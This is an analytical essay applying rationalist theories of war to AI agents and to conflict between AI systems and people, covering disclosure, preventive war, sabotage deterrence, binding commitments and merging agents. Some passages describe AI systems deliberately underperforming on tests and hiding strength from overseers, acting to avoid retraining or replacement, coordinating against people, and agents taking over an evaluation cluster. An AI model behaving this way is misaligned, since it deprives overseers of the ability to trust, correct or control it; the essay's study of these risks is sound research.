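DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a more tolerant program, using Oesterheld's idea of cooperating with a small probability and otherwise responding to what the other program does. Their design hides from each program how deep in a chain of simulations that program is running, since a program that could detect its depth might cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game. Tolerance makes the design slightly exploitable. If the small probability is 1 per cent, an agent that submits some other program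 can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

An agent that shows its code to prove its commitments may also reveal the secrets stored with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that each agent could put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only permitted information, and the box would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The agents would not need a neutral judge, but they would have to trust the box. Developers who worked separately might also build devices that cannot recognise each other.

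Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 sequence, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, gives two reasons why rational agents might still withhold information. The computation may be too demanding, and adopting the technology early may be too risky, because an agent that opens itself to inspection before its rivals do exposes itself without learning anything in return.

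### Which premises hold for AI

The assumption that artificial agents can disclose private information is the one most favourable to peace between them. An agent could in principle let a rival test a copy of it in thousands of simulated crises, which a government cannot do with its cabinet, but it is hard to prove that the copy is genuine. Disclosure could also harm an agent more than it would have harmed Japan in 1904, because a rival that obtained the agent's parameters would learn its plans and could also use its abilities.

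Other premises are weaker for AI than for states. Governments have centuries of wars from which to estimate their chances, but there has never been a war between advanced artificial agents. Agents that different developers have trained on different data could see the same evidence and still disagree about who would win. Harsanyi's argument would not apply to them, and disclosure alone would not help. If A still put its chance of winning at 75 per cent and B put its own at 50 after each had shown the other everything, their demands would still add up to 105. Two rivals that ran copies of the same model might disagree less. Fearon rules out a love of risk because leaders want to keep the territory and power they have, but that reason need not apply to an agent, whose attitude to risk depends on its training.

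Information can be private only if somebody has it. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and the model may not have this information either. Shared ignorance is harmless. If neither A nor B knew whether A's chance of winning was 80 or 40 per cent, and both thought these equally likely, they would both use 60 per cent and could settle anywhere between 50 and 70. In this bargaining model, the danger begins when A tests itself in private. If both sides watch the test, there is a bargaining range whatever the result.

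Better knowledge of one's own stakes can make disaster less likely or more likely. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two parties that keep escalating until one gives in or a disaster that neither controls strikes both. Each has only an estimate of what it would gain by winning. If the parties start out alike and both estimates become more accurate, disaster becomes less likely. Some parties learn that they have little to gain and give in sooner, while others learn that they have a lot to gain and hold out longer. The first effect is stronger because the confrontation ends as soon as either party gives in. If the parties start out different, a small improvement in one side's estimate can make disaster more likely.

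This differs from the case of A and B because A's strength affects what B can expect from a war, whereas A's stake matters only to A. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about cases involving private information about strength, and the parties in their model cannot offer each other a settlement. Still, a developer who privately measures an agent's strength might increase the risk of conflict, while one who helps the agent work out how much it cares about a dispute might reduce it.

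Disclosure between an artificial agent and people would go mostly one way. People who hold an agent's parameters can test it repeatedly, although it may have a reason to perform badly on purpose. The agent cannot inspect people in the same way, and they cannot bind themselves to spare it regardless of what they find. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, a strong agent discloses its strength only because the other side has made a binding commitment, so an agent dealing with people would have reason to hide its strength.

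Disputes between states that use AI remain close to Fearon's original case. A government may secretly have an AI system that finds flaws in its rival's software, but it cannot easily prove it has the system without revealing some of the flaws, which the rival would then fix. If it says nothing, the rival will make the offer it would make to a weaker government.

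## Rapidly shifting power and preventive conflict

Two sides that know everything about each other's strength can still go to war. Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that theorists who looked only at private information misread some wars. In the 1930s, Britain made increasingly large concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. By the time it went to war, after he had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it had become more confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede, and what it had learned made war more likely.

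Even without uncertainty, war can start because one side's power is growing. The rising side can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this preventive war.

### Two periods

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 in each of two periods. The winner of a war takes everything that remains, and each side loses 20 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 10 per cent in the first period and 90 per cent in the second, and both sides know this.

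If B fights now, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning 200 and loses 20 from the fighting, so it expects 160. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize of 100 in the first period. In the second, A could expect 70 from fighting and will not settle for less, so B gets at most 30. Waiting is worth at most 130, so B attacks.

The war wastes 40, so a deal could have left both sides better off. A expects nothing from a war now, because a 10 per cent chance of 200 only covers its costs, while B expects 160. If A gave B the whole prize in the first period and 65 in the second, B would get 165 and A would get 35. But in the second period A could expect 70 from fighting instead of 35 from the deal, so B knows that A would break it.

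If A's chance rises only to 50 per cent, A can expect 30 from fighting in the second period. B could then keep up to 70, so waiting is worth up to 170 to B. Peace is possible, but only if B can bargain for at least 60 in the second period, even though the two sides will then be equally strong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides, assumes that the rising side makes all the offers. Under that rule, the declining side attacks whenever the rising side's chance of winning will more than double, so a rise from 10 to 50 per cent also leads to war.

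The table shows what B can expect. The figures for waiting assume that A gives up the whole prize in the first period.

| A's chance of winning in the second period | B fights now | B waits and sets the later terms | B waits and A sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 160 | 200 | 170 |
| 50% | 160 | 170 | 130 |
| 90% | 160 | 130 | 100 |

### Powell's condition

Powell generalised this reasoning to prizes that arrive period after period. Let V be the total value of all present and future prizes, and let a(t) and b(t) be what A and B could each secure at time t by fighting. The discount factor δ, a number between zero and one, shows how much a payoff loses in value if it arrives one period later. War is certain if

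δa(t + 1) − a(t) > V − [a(t) + b(t)]

The left side is how much more A can secure by fighting one period later. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the value the two parties save by not fighting. Rational parties with full information will therefore fight if one party's power grows by more in a single period than a war would waste.

In the example, there is no discounting and V is 200. By fighting now, A can secure nothing and B can secure 160, so the surplus is 40. What A can secure grows by 70 if its chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, and by 30 if it rises to 50 per cent. The condition is met in the first case, so war is certain. It is not met in the second, but war can still happen, depending on who has the stronger bargaining position.

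If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, war is certain when A's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d). A war that destroyed a fifth of the value would require a rise of more than 25 percentage points. A war that destroyed half or more could never meet the condition, because it would require a rise of more than 100 points. If B could settle the dispute by force while destroying only 2 per cent of the value, a rise of just over 2 points would be enough. Less destructive ways of attacking therefore make preventive conflict more likely, which matters for AI because a cyberattack destroys much less than an invasion.

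Powell showed that the same condition explains some wars that begin because striking first gives an advantage, and some disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. He also described a kind of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may decide that eliminating the rival would be cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. People who had to guard against a hostile AI system forever might make a similar calculation.

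### Goldstein on war between AI and people

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, July 2025) applied these ideas to AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. The systems would also have to act together. Goldstein suggested that they could form a government, using online polls to make decisions and digital currency to pool resources, or fight a guerrilla war inside an existing state, which would take much less coordination.

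Goldstein's first cause of war is disagreement about who would win. The odds are hard to estimate because there has never been a war between people and AI systems, nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Goldstein recognised that uncertainty alone would not cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way. But people and AI systems might draw different conclusions from the same data, and people who regard AI as a docile tool might think they were certain to win. If they did, then with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, as in the earlier bargaining example, no settlement would satisfy both sides if the AI side put its own chance of winning above 20 per cent.

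The second cause of conflict is shifting power, and here people are the side losing it. Goldstein expected AI systems to become stronger for three reasons: performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. He also thought some bargains would be hard to reach because the bargains themselves would shift power. For example, if people let a system improve itself a little, they would face a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, and if the system accepted an off-switch, it would become weaker.

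Goldstein saw no obvious compromise on self-improvement, but a 1996 paper by Fearon, which Powell discusses, suggests one may exist. In Fearon's model, two states bargain over territory that also affects who would win a war. They never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power, because the side that is gaining can ask for a little at a time. They may fight if one more concession, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly change the balance of power. A limited right to self-improvement might therefore be negotiable if people could enforce the limits and no small improvement led to a large gain in power.

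Goldstein's last cause concerns how wars escalate. He treated the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Schelling argued that enemies hold back by recognising the same conspicuous stopping places, such as a shoreline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein called these focal points and thought many would be missing in a war between humans and AI systems. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for restraint, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

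He classed this as a commitment problem, but in a stag hunt neither side wants to break a limit that it expects the other to keep. The difficulty is finding a limit that both recognise. Powell treats such coordination problems separately from commitment problems.

Goldstein proposed remedies for each cause. Better tests of military abilities, war games and research into how models work would reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and on AI systems improving other AI systems, would slow the shift in power. To create focal points, developers could separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or governments could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. He also revived the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists", which state what each side would destroy in retaliation for a given loss. Such a list might match each human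 city with a computing cluster. Trade, property rights and democratic institutions that include AI systems might make peace more attractive. Developers could also build AI systems with different designs, which might find it harder to act together.

Some of these remedies could undermine others. AI systems that cannot act together also cannot make a promise that binds them all. Granting AI systems territory and property would shift power towards them, because both are resources. Limiting growth addresses the shift most directly, but people would have to impose the limit on every developer.

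The declining party could also be the AI system. A system that expects its developer to retrain or replace it next month may have reason to act while it still can. The developer may not need a war to prevent a future danger, because it can stop running the system if it controls all the copies.

### Does capability grow in jumps?

Goldstein thought that sudden gains might be among the most dangerous. He cited a 2022 study by Jason Wei and colleagues, who found that as training compute increased, models abruptly became able to do tasks they had previously failed. The way researchers score tasks can partly produce this pattern. Suppose a task has 20 steps and counts as complete only if every step succeeds. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent, it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent, it completes 82 per cent.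 An attack may also fail if any one step does, so a gradual improvement in skill could steeply raise the chance of winning.

More recent assessments point to fast growth more than to sudden jumps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the help AI gives to AI researchers will increase smoothly. But MIRI also points out that further training and added tools can extend a finished model's abilities in ways its developers did not foresee.

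In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, predicted that AI capabilities would improve much faster within a year or two as AI systems automate AI research. His forecast does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. He also discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. An event like this can suddenly change what others believe about an AI system's power, even if its abilities grew gradually.

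Gradual growth is not necessarily safe either. Goldstein cited Fearon's 1996 paper for the claim that rational parties can avoid war when power shifts continuously. But in Fearon's model, power shifts because one side makes concessions, and the two sides can make each concession as small as they like. Growth in AI capabilities does not depend on concessions, so a rival cannot divide that growth into safe steps without some control over development.

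The risk of war depends on how much power shifts in the time the two sides need to renegotiate. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning steadily from 10 to 90 per cent over a year, and war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute. If the two sides can renegotiate every three months, each shift is 20 points, below the 25 that would make war certain. If they need six months, each shift is 40 points and war is certain. Governments that take months to agree on a policy could therefore face the same danger from a steady shift in power as from a sudden one.

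### Sabotage between states

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to manage this danger. They expected any great power to sabotage a rival's AI project that approached dominance, perhaps by covertly spoiling training runs or, if that failed, by attacking data centres. They argued that if every government expects this, none will try to gain a monopoly. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). To keep it stable, they recommended that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

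Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the proposal by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn these threats into deterrence. In the two-period example, MAIM replaces the promise that A cannot make. If B can reliably wreck A's project, A's chance of winning never reaches 90 per cent, so B has no reason to start a war now. But this requires A's project to remain vulnerable, whereas Wohlstetter argued that nuclear deterrence needs weapons that can survive an attack. A government that hid or fortified its data centres would give its rival a reason to attack early.

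Critics doubt that governments could agree on when to attack. Wildeford pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks suggested that the red line for MAIM could be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and expected such a project to take months and be visible to rivals. MIRI replied that this red line would leave almost no time to react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack.

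A rival also has to know what is happening inside a project, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that this is harder than the proposal's proponents acknowledge. Suppose B sets the terms in both periods of the example but does not know whether A's project is harmless or transformative. Waiting is worth 200 to B if the project is harmless and 130 if it would raise A's chance of winning to 90 per cent, while fighting now is worth 160. B therefore attacks if it thinks the probability of a transformative project is above 57 per cent, so it would sometimes attack a harmless one. Inspections would prevent such mistakes, and the proponents hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considered this circular, because a government cannot threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect.

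Sabotage may also only delay a project. According to MIRI, developers whose training run was spoiled could return to an earlier saved version, and an attack on hardware would probably miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI described a small number of tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. It concluded that an effective threat would have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

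Delay can still be useful under Powell's condition because slower growth means a smaller shift in power in each period. Sabotage that spread A's rise over more time could make a settlement possible if the attacks did not themselves cause a war and the governments used the time to negotiate. MIRI preferred to draw the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power. Rivals can observe these activities more easily, but the earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

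### Binding a stronger successor

A state that cannot bind itself to future behavior can try to reassure a fearful rival through acts of restraint that require sacrifice. An artificial agent might be able to make a binding promise. In the two-period example, A gets nothing from an immediate war, but it would get 35 if it could commit to leaving B 65 in the second period.

B does not need complete proof that A's promise will hold. Suppose B would get 65 if the promise held and 30 if it failed. Waiting would then be better for B than fighting if B thought the promise had at least an 86 per cent chance of holding. If A promised 90 instead, a 50 per cent chance would be enough, and A would still keep 10. An agent whose promise is doubtful can therefore compensate by offering more, up to a point.

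But the agent would have to prove that its promise binds every copy and successor, as well as any other system it might build or pay to act on its behalf. It can show a rival its own code, but the code does not reveal whether an unbound copy is running elsewhere. The agent also has to provide the proof while it is still weak, and a much more capable successor may find a way around a rule that its predecessor thought had no loopholes. If the agent instead promised not to become stronger, it would have to show that nobody was secretly improving a copy.

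The proof must also cover the developer, who could retrain the agent. The developer could make the promise credible by giving up that ability, but it could not then correct the agent if something went wrong. A government that entrusted a treaty to such an agent would likewise give up the power to change its own policy.

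## Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's third explanation of war covers disputes that seem to have no acceptable settlement. Under this explanation, called issue indivisibility, the two sides cannot split the disputed good in any way that both would accept.

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, with odds of 60 to 40 and costs of 10 each, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both sides preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70 to fighting. But suppose the prize is a crown that only one prince can wear. Whichever side's candidate gets it, the other side gets nothing and would rather fight, because war is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B.

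This works only if war does fairly little damage. If the damage to B were worth 45, B would expect to end up worse off by fighting and would let A have the crown. If the damage to each side were worth 70, neither would want to fight an opponent who was sure to fight back, and the dispute would resemble a game of Chicken.

### Thrones, holy places and homelands

The crown is Fearon's own example, taken from the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon accepted that such a dispute could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubted that the nature of the good itself was often the obstacle to a settlement. Most disputes involve several issues, and governments can pay each other or link one quarrel to another. A could take the crown and give B something worth between 30 and 50. The United States bought Louisiana from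 France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Even when only two outcomes are possible, the parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them.

Fearon knew that governments often find such arrangements impossible, and he concluded that the obstacle is usually domestic politics. Probably nobody proposed in 1870 that a Hapsburg and a Hohenzollern take turns as king, because the idea would have broken too many conventions to work at home. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for seventeenth- and eighteenth-century princes.

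Other scholars thought indivisibility was more common and more important, and Powell summarised their work before disputing it. Ron Hassner argued that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, which makes disputes over them harder to settle, and that any disputed territory comes to look indivisible as the dispute continues. Stacie Goddard argued that indivisibility depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain. Monica Toft used the indivisibility of territory to explain ethnic violence, in which groups fight over land they regard as their homeland. Goddard's account and Hassner's second argument resemble Fearon's because they trace the difficulty to what people do during a dispute. Goddard and Hassner disagree with him mainly about how often indivisibility prevents a settlement.

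### A simulated war and its loser

Powell argued that even an indivisible good does not explain war. In Clifton's illustration of the argument, two countries dispute a territory that neither can split, and both trust a program that simulates the war. They run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. With the figures above, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while the simulation is worth 60 and 40. Each side gains the 10 it would have lost by fighting.

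In Clifton's version, each country can surrender or take part in the simulated fight, but neither can ignore the result and start a real war. Powell's objection to the usual account of indivisibility depends on countries having that option. If A wins the draw, B gets nothing but can expect 30 from going to war. If B wins, A can expect 50 from war. Whoever loses will fight, so the draw doesn't prevent war. Both sides prefer the lottery to war, but they have a commitment problem because neither can trust the other to accept losing. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. He concluded that indivisibility is not a separate rationalist explanation for war, which leaves two instead of three.

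Both sides must be bound by the result. If only B is bound, A wins the territory 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fights, with an expected payoff of 50, so its overall expected payoff is 80. B's is only 12, so B would do better to fight at once.

A neutral party could hold the territory and hand it to the winner of the draw, which would help if possession made the territory much easier to defend. If B's chance of retaking it fell to 10 per cent, for example, B's expected gain from fighting would only equal its losses. But few governments could hand a homeland to a neutral party and then explain to their citizens that they had lost it in a random draw. Artificial agents might find this easier if they could bind themselves through their code or build a successor that accepts the result.

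Powell's argument also applies to parties that like to gamble, whom Fearon excluded to guarantee a bargaining range. Such parties may reject every division of the prize, but they would still prefer a lottery with the same odds to a war, because the lottery avoids the cost of war. But the argument requires the two sides to agree on the odds. If A and B put their own chances at 75 and 50 per cent, as in the earlier example, no lottery satisfies both, just as no split did, so the simulator must first change at least one side's estimate.

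The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 taxonomy treats indivisible stakes as a separate cause of conflict only when the agents also cannot randomise. Two agents that do not trust each other to randomise fairly could each seal a random number, then open both and let the sum decide who gets the stake. But the agent that opens second can see that it has lost and refuse to open its number, which is again a commitment problem.

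### Agents with expansive goals

Fearon's side payments work because governments care about many things. Clifton's agenda is largely about AI systems with "expansive goals", which can make use of almost any amount of resources. If an agent has only one such goal and can use every resource to pursue it, a rival can offer it only a larger share of the same prize. Whether a split is possible then depends on how each agent values partial shares.

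The table uses the same odds and costs as before. The whole prize is worth 100 to each agent, and both have the same kind of goal.

| Goal | Value of half the prize | Share A demands | Share B demands | Splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each further unit adds less (value follows the square root of the share) | 71 | 25 | 9 | A gets 25 to 91 |
| Every unit adds the same | 50 | 50 | 30 | A gets 50 to 70 |
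| Value rises steeply near full control (value follows the square of the share) | 25 | 71 | 55 | None |
| Only the whole prize counts | 0 | 100 | 100 | None |

An agent that wants as much as possible is therefore an ordinary bargainer. The last two cases are the difficult ones. An agent whose value rises steeply with its share would rather have a 60 per cent chance of everything, worth 60 to it, than a certain 60 per cent share, worth 36. An agent that counts the survival of any rival as a total loss belongs in the last row, because leaving the rival 1 per cent is as bad for it as leaving the rival everything. Needing a minimum amount does not by itself make the prize indivisible. If each agent needs 40 units and has no use for more, any split from 40–60 to 60–40 satisfies both.

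Under all four goals, a binding lottery with the same odds as war is worth 60 to one agent and 40 to the other, so both prefer it to fighting. Agents in the first row would do better to divide the prize 60 to 40, which would give them 77 and 63. Agents in the last row have no better option than the lottery, and they are also the hardest to hold to its result, because a penalty cannot deter an agent that has lost everything it cares about. Such an agent's commitment would have to remove its ability to fight or change its goal.

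Researchers disagree about which of these goals AI systems are likely to have. Shulman argued in a 2011 abstract that, with a narrow class of exceptions, AI systems with very different goals would tend to avoid risks with their resources, which corresponds to the first row. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power, but argues that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are also the agents that would demand the most in a settlement.

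How an agent values additional resources also affects whether people could buy it off. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, that has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control. If every unit of resources is worth the same to the system, it will cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. People might not want to give up that much, the system might not believe their offer, and the resources it received could help it seize the rest. If the value it places on resources is proportional to the square root of its share, a little over a quarter would be enough.

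Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AI systems to be cautious, for example to choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but the caution would have to hold when the stakes were astronomical. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) begins to test whether it would, using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The small model's choices are weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do when it could seize power.

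### Merging two goals

Two artificial agents might be able to avoid the problem of keeping a bargain by becoming one agent. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that can trade or merge. Agents that trade have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Agents that merge would build a third system to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, transfer all their assets to it and check its design once. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing system was running, and that any society of AI systems might end up merging into one.

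Weighting the two goals by strength, which with the odds above means 60 per cent for A's and 40 for B's, does not divide the resources 60 to 40. If every unit is worth the same to both agents, the merged system gains 0.6 from each unit it uses for A's goal and 0.4 from each unit it uses for B's, so it uses everything for A's. B expects 30 from war, so it will refuse to merge. If each further unit adds less, as in the first row of the table, the merged system gives A's goal 69 units and B's 31, which both agents prefer to war.

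In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai found a similar failure. One system wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples, and neither values anything less. If they merged into a system that maximised the average of their goals, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference. The system with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. It would agree if the merged system tossed a coin, but under standard decision theory a coin toss between two options is never better than the better option, so the merged system would have no reason to toss one.

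The agents could instead draw lots before the merged system starts and have it pursue only the winner's goal. This improves on Clifton's simulated conflict because the loser has nothing left to fight with if both agents have already handed their assets to the merged system.

Merging still depends on demanding assumptions. The agents need to agree on the weights or the odds, which may be what they were fighting about. They also need a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would not change how A behaves alone, but it would let A's goal dominate the average. Each agent must be sure that the other has not held back assets or copies of itself. Machine learning also does not normally produce systems with an explicit utility function that someone could copy into another system.

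Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AI systems find a locked safe, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2 to them, and the contents are worth 3, so each system expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. It would expect only 1.35 from trying either one, which is less than 2, and would leave the safe shut, so both systems would rather stay separate.

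If AI systems kept the peace by merging, people might still not be protected. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with laws that also protected human property. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that systems able to merge would not need such laws. It adds that a system that lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't, so developers who keep that control might put their system at a disadvantage.

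### When fighting costs the agents little

Powell's lottery is better than war because it avoids the cost of fighting. If war costs A and B only 1 each, the bargaining range shrinks to between 59 and 61, and they may see no deal that both would accept once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 102 per cent. War might cost an artificial agent this little if it has copies elsewhere and no soldiers to lose. An expansive goal also makes the cost of war smaller relative to the prize. A loss of 10 is a tenth of a prize of 100 but a thousandth of a prize of 10,000.

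If an agent gains from the fighting itself, the bargaining range can disappear. Fearon noted that his puzzle assumes states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose A enjoys it enough to gain 15 from fighting, even after subtracting its losses. War is then worth 75 to A and 30 to B. Together these exceed the value of the prize, so neither a split nor a lottery can give both sides as much as war would.

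Strong enough spite can also eliminate the bargaining range, as in the earlier territory example, and a lottery does not help in that case. If each agent subtracts the other's full payoff from its own, war and the lottery are both worth 20 to A and −20 to B, so neither has a reason to prefer the lottery.

Clifton and colleagues discuss such agents under the heading "Conflict isn't Costly". Besides spite, they describe an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. Unlike Schelling's buyer and seller, who would both like to undo their bets, neither agent would want to change course. Clifton and colleagues thought such extreme cases quite unlikely, but milder versions narrow the bargaining range and so make the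 other causes of war more dangerous.

Training could produce such preferences if it rewards agents for beating their opponents. If an agent is scored on its lead over a rival, giving up 1 point to make the rival lose 3 raises its score by 2. The three authors suggested that developers identify and remove training environments that reward this, as long as doing so leaves their agents competitive. Developers would have reason to remove them even if the agents did not mind fighting, because a war that does the agents little harm could still destroy much of what people value.

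## Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first

Two sides with no quarrel worth a war may still fight because each thinks the other is about to attack. In Schelling's example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Such an attack is pre-emptive, meant to forestall a blow that seems imminent, whereas a preventive attack on a rising rival is meant to forestall a later loss of power. A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side would gain by striking first.

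### Does fear feed on itself?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small temptation to attack could grow as each player took the other's fear into account, even if both were rational. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each player. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. So neither player has a reason to attack if the other will stay peaceful. Schelling then added a probability, known to both, that each player will attack against their own interest, either irrationally or by mistake.

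Suppose this probability is 20 per cent. A player who attacks gets 0.5 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.4. Waiting is better, with an average of 0.7. Both players can work this out, so each knows that the other will choose to wait, and the fear does not grow. At 60 per cent, attacking averages 0.2 and waiting 0.1, so a player who faces that risk attacks, and the other, foreseeing this, attacks too. Below 50 per cent, the players' fears make no difference to what they choose, and above it they make war certain, so the fears never produce a gradually rising risk of war.

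The spiral came back when Schelling dropped the assumption that players attack only by choice. If the householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot without meaning to, and the burglar can see this, each man's nervousness increases the other's. Governments face a similar problem with warning systems. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, each of which could set off a mistaken retaliation. A government that sees a higher risk of attack from its rival will usually make its own system more sensitive, which raises the risk to the rival.

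Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each raises its own risk of a mistaken attack by half a point for every point the other's risk rises. A mishap that adds 1 point to one side's risk then eventually raises that side's risk by about 1.3 points and the other's by 0.7. If each matches the other point for point, the risks keep climbing. Even when the risks level off, both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, so rational players can be stuck with a danger neither wants. An agreement would be hard to enforce because neither side can see how the other's officers will interpret a doubtful signal. Schelling suggested that a rich country might pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two countries to distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him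 one.

In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, the historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) traced this mathematics to Schelling's training as an economist. In the 1940s, Schelling built models of national income in which a stable economy returns to balance after a shock, and he later used the same method to study nuclear deterrence. He was addressing a current danger. In 1957, the US Air Force began keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. While Schelling was writing, the Soviet foreign minister warned that two bomber fleets launched by mistake might meet over the Arctic and each take the other as proof of an attack.

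### Protecting weapons instead of people

Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on the weapons that survive a surprise attack, and he called the ability to retaliate with them a "strike-second" capability. He thought American leaders who tried to match Soviet bombers and missiles had confused this with the ability to strike first. A force that matched the Soviet one might still be unable to retaliate, because one outdated bomb could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. Schelling made the same point with Old West gunfights. A revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so whoever drew first had an advantage. If both men were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first.

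A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, but one that can hit only cities does not. Arms controllers who accepted this reasoning wanted to protect each side's retaliatory weapons, even though those weapons threatened the most people. Schelling thought that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, but that Americans should perhaps hope it would fail, because both sides would feel safer if neither could find the other's submarines.

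He also showed that fewer weapons can be more dangerous. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A rival could therefore gain a decisive advantage by cheating much more easily under a low limit than under a high one.

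Protected forces also make false alarms less dangerous, because a government that can still retaliate tomorrow does not have to decide within minutes. Wilson writes that Wohlstetter and others adopted the word "stability" to support basing plans they had worked out years earlier. This helps explain why the idea became popular so quickly, but it does not change the calculation of what a side would gain by striking first.

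### When no settlement holds

Fearon treated first-strike advantages as a kind of commitment problem, because neither side can credibly promise not to use them. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 100, whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. Attacking first is then worth 60 to either side, so each would need at least 60 to settle, but there is only 100 to divide. If both attack at once with even chances, each expects 40. Both would prefer an equal split, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

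In general, no settlement is stable if moving first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war. Here, attacking first instead of second raises a side's chance from 30 to 70 per cent, a gain of 40 points, while the combined costs are 20 points.

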